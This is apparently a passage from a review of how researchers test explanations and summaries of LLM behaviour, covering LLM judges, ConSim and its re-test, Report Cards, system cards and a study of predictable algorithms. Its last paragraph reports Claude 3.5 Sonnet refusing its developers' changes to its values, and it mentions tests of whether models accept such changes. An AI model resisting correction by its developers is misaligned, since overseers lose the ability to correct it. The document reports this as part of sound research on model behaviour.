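The examples fit this suspicion. The sentence about Woolf also mentions an invention of 1804, which could answer a different question about the passage, but the rewritten version omits it. Another follow-up asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge guessed 1890. With the step-by-step reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

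Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points on the other two models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama.

The ranking also depends partly on the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge for Llama, step-by-step reasoning still gave the largest gain, 17.9 points, but the gain from the quoted sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. The study had no human readers, so it doesn't show which form would help a person.

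### Judges that can do without the explanation

A judge may also predict a model's answer by solving the task. Someone who knows the capital of France can predict how most chatbots will answer when asked to name it, without knowing anything about how they work.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) is an automated test for explanations of text classifiers, such as a model that guesses a person's occupation from a short biography. An LLM reads a description of the task and examples with the classifier's outputs, then predicts the outputs for new texts. Explanations may accompany the description and the examples, but never the new texts, where they could reveal the classifier's output. The researchers used LLMs to approximate human participants in larger experiments, and did not claim that LLMs could replace studies of people.

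In September 2026, a partly overlapping team published a critical re-test, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), which found that explanations changed the judges' predictions only slightly. On several datasets, the main judge matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time when it had only the task description and class names, with no examples or explanations.

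Half of the test texts were ones the classifier got right, and half were ones it got wrong. A judge that always gave the true answer would have scored 50 per cent. To reach 70 per cent, the judge must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes. Two models can evidently make many of the same mistakes without either having an explanation of the other.

Good and bad explanations could also receive the same score. One method produced words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth" to describe what the classifier associated with dentists. Another produced "Scholarship" and "Professor", and marked them as evidence against the dentist class. On a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the judge scored 71.2 per cent on average with either method.

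*ConSim* had tried to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that a judge could not simply name the right occupation. In the re-test, the researchers found a flaw in this remedy. They added an "explanation" that only revealed the name behind each label, for example that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It gave no reason for any prediction, yet it beat every genuine method of the same type.

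A judge's score can thus understate or overstate how good an explanation is. Even a good explanation can barely improve the score when the judge can solve the task alone, and an explanation can earn a high score by revealing something the judge needs that the task hides. In Poché and colleagues' study, the gains from explanations were small but mostly real. They were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where the judges had more trouble on their own.

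Mayne and colleagues, and Hong and Roth, subtracted the judge's accuracy without explanations from its accuracy with them, which corrects for what the judge could do alone. But this doesn't correct for leaked information, as the Wikipedia experiment suggests. Poché and colleagues recommend including an uninformative explanation that leaks the labels, and more of the cases that the explained model gets wrong. Their experiments used classifiers, so they don't show how large either problem is for explanations of chatbots.

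### Report cards for a topic

An explanation of one answer can't describe how an LLM usually behaves. In *Report Cards*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used LLMs to write summaries of other LLMs' behaviour on a topic, such as high-school physics or reactions to proposed changes in the model's values. Each summary, or card, has about ten entries of a few sentences each. According to the physics card for one version of Llama 3, the model has a solid understanding of Newton's laws but makes errors in identifying action-reaction pairs.

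Each card covers one topic, so it is closer to a subgroup summary than to a global summary of the model. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the cards in stages:

1. It reads a small batch of questions with the tested model's answers and drafts a card.
2. It reads another batch and writes a separate summary of that.
3. The program adds the new summary to the card. If the result is too long, Claude merges the two.
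4. The second and third steps repeat with further batches.

When Claude read all the answers at once instead, the cards tended to be too general.

To measure specificity, the researchers gave another LLM two cards and two models' answers to a three-question quiz, and asked it to match each card to a set of answers. Guessing would be right half the time. They compared the cards with two alternatives. One replaced each card with a few sample answers from the model. The other used no text and assigned the better set of quiz answers to the model with the higher overall score.

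| Topic | Report cards | Sample answers | Overall scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High-school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High-school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Accepting changes to its values | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |

On the school subjects, the cards did little better than the overall scores, although the scores method used information about which quiz answers were correct. The cards were more informative about the last two topics, which concern a model's attitudes. Sample answers did even better on these topics, but partly because they revealed each model's writing style. When the researchers removed stylistic clues from the quiz answers, the cards did better than the sample answers.

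To test whether the cards were faithful, the researchers had a judge read pairs of cards and choose the stronger model, then compared the resulting ranking with one based on the models' actual answers. The ranking from the cards matched it better than rankings from sample answers or the models' general reputation did. But this test can't confirm individual statements, because a card that exaggerated a strong model's grasp of electromagnetism could still lead the judge to rank that model correctly.

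Eighteen volunteers supplied 230 sets of ratings to test the cards' readability. For each set, they saw one question, the model's answer and the relevant part of the model's card, and rated the excerpt from 1 to 5 for clarity, relevance and informativeness. The averages were all above 4. These ratings measure whether an excerpt seems to fit an answer the reader has already seen. The volunteers were not asked to predict the model's behavior from a card.

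Such a test would probably reveal gaps. According to one card, a small Llama model "struggles with combinatorial concepts", and the model did fail when asked how many ways to draw three playing cards of different suits. A reader of the card might have predicted that failure. But "struggles" could mean that the model fails on a third of such problems or on nearly all, and the reader would have to guess whether it could solve an easier one.

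### Model cards and system cards

Developers publish longer descriptions of their own models. A model card documents a model's main characteristics and intended uses, and a system card usually also reports tests of its abilities and risks. These come closest to global summaries of an LLM, although they cover only the behaviour that someone chose to test. Developers can also use them to disclose gaps in testing. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no workable test dedicated to whether the model's stated reasoning was faithful.

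Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study of non-experts by Bracamonte and colleagues to support keeping model cards concise, and a 2022 study by Crisan and colleagues to support making them interactive. Both are sensible aims, but a short, well-organised card may still leave readers with the wrong expectations.

A direct test would be to have people predict a model's replies to new requests, with the card given to only some of the participants. The comparison group is essential because most people already have beliefs about chatbots. Researchers could also give people the matching task that Yang and colleagues gave to an LLM, to see whether readers can tell two models apart from their descriptions.

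### When a single concept is enough

A complicated model may still behave in a way that is easy to describe. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an LLM that decides whether a social media post is about politics. Most people could predict its decisions without knowing anything about its billions of parameters, because they already know what politics is.

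Their theory is that people can predict an algorithm accurately if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- **Available:** people recognise the concept the algorithm uses and can bring it to mind.
- **Compact:** the algorithm's behaviour fits into a single concept, as opposed to a collection of unrelated ones.
- **Aligned:** people and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way.

The researchers tested this with 1,250 participants and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Each participant saw a feed ranked by one of the algorithms, with no description of how it worked. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

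Accuracy was highest for algorithms that met all three conditions, including complex ones based on LLMs. It was close to chance for algorithms that failed any of them, even ones that only counted certain words. Accuracy depended on whether people had a suitable concept, not on how much computation the algorithm did.

This suggests that readers could learn a lot about a complex model from one sentence, such as "The feed puts the most political posts first". But the experiment didn't test such sentences, and participants had to work out the concept from a ranked list. A written summary could make that unnecessary, and might help most when the concept is familiar but hard to spot. It could also make people overconfident, as GPT-4's explanations did.

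A reader may apply the words of a summary differently from the algorithm it describes. If their judgements of which of two posts is more political differ in 40 per cent of cases, a reader who applies the summary perfectly will predict only 60 per cent of the rankings. The summary's fidelity therefore depends on who reads it, unlike that of a rule such as "debts below 40 per cent of income".

The result also doesn't mean that one sentence could summarise a general-purpose chatbot. No single concept covers writing poems, correcting code and answering medical questions, though one might cover a narrower kind of behaviour. According to its report card, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refuses changes that would compromise its core values. In one test, it refused to let its developers make it promote medical cannabis for every injury or illness. A reader could have predicted this refusal from the card, but only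 by assuming that Claude would treat careful medical advice as one of those values.
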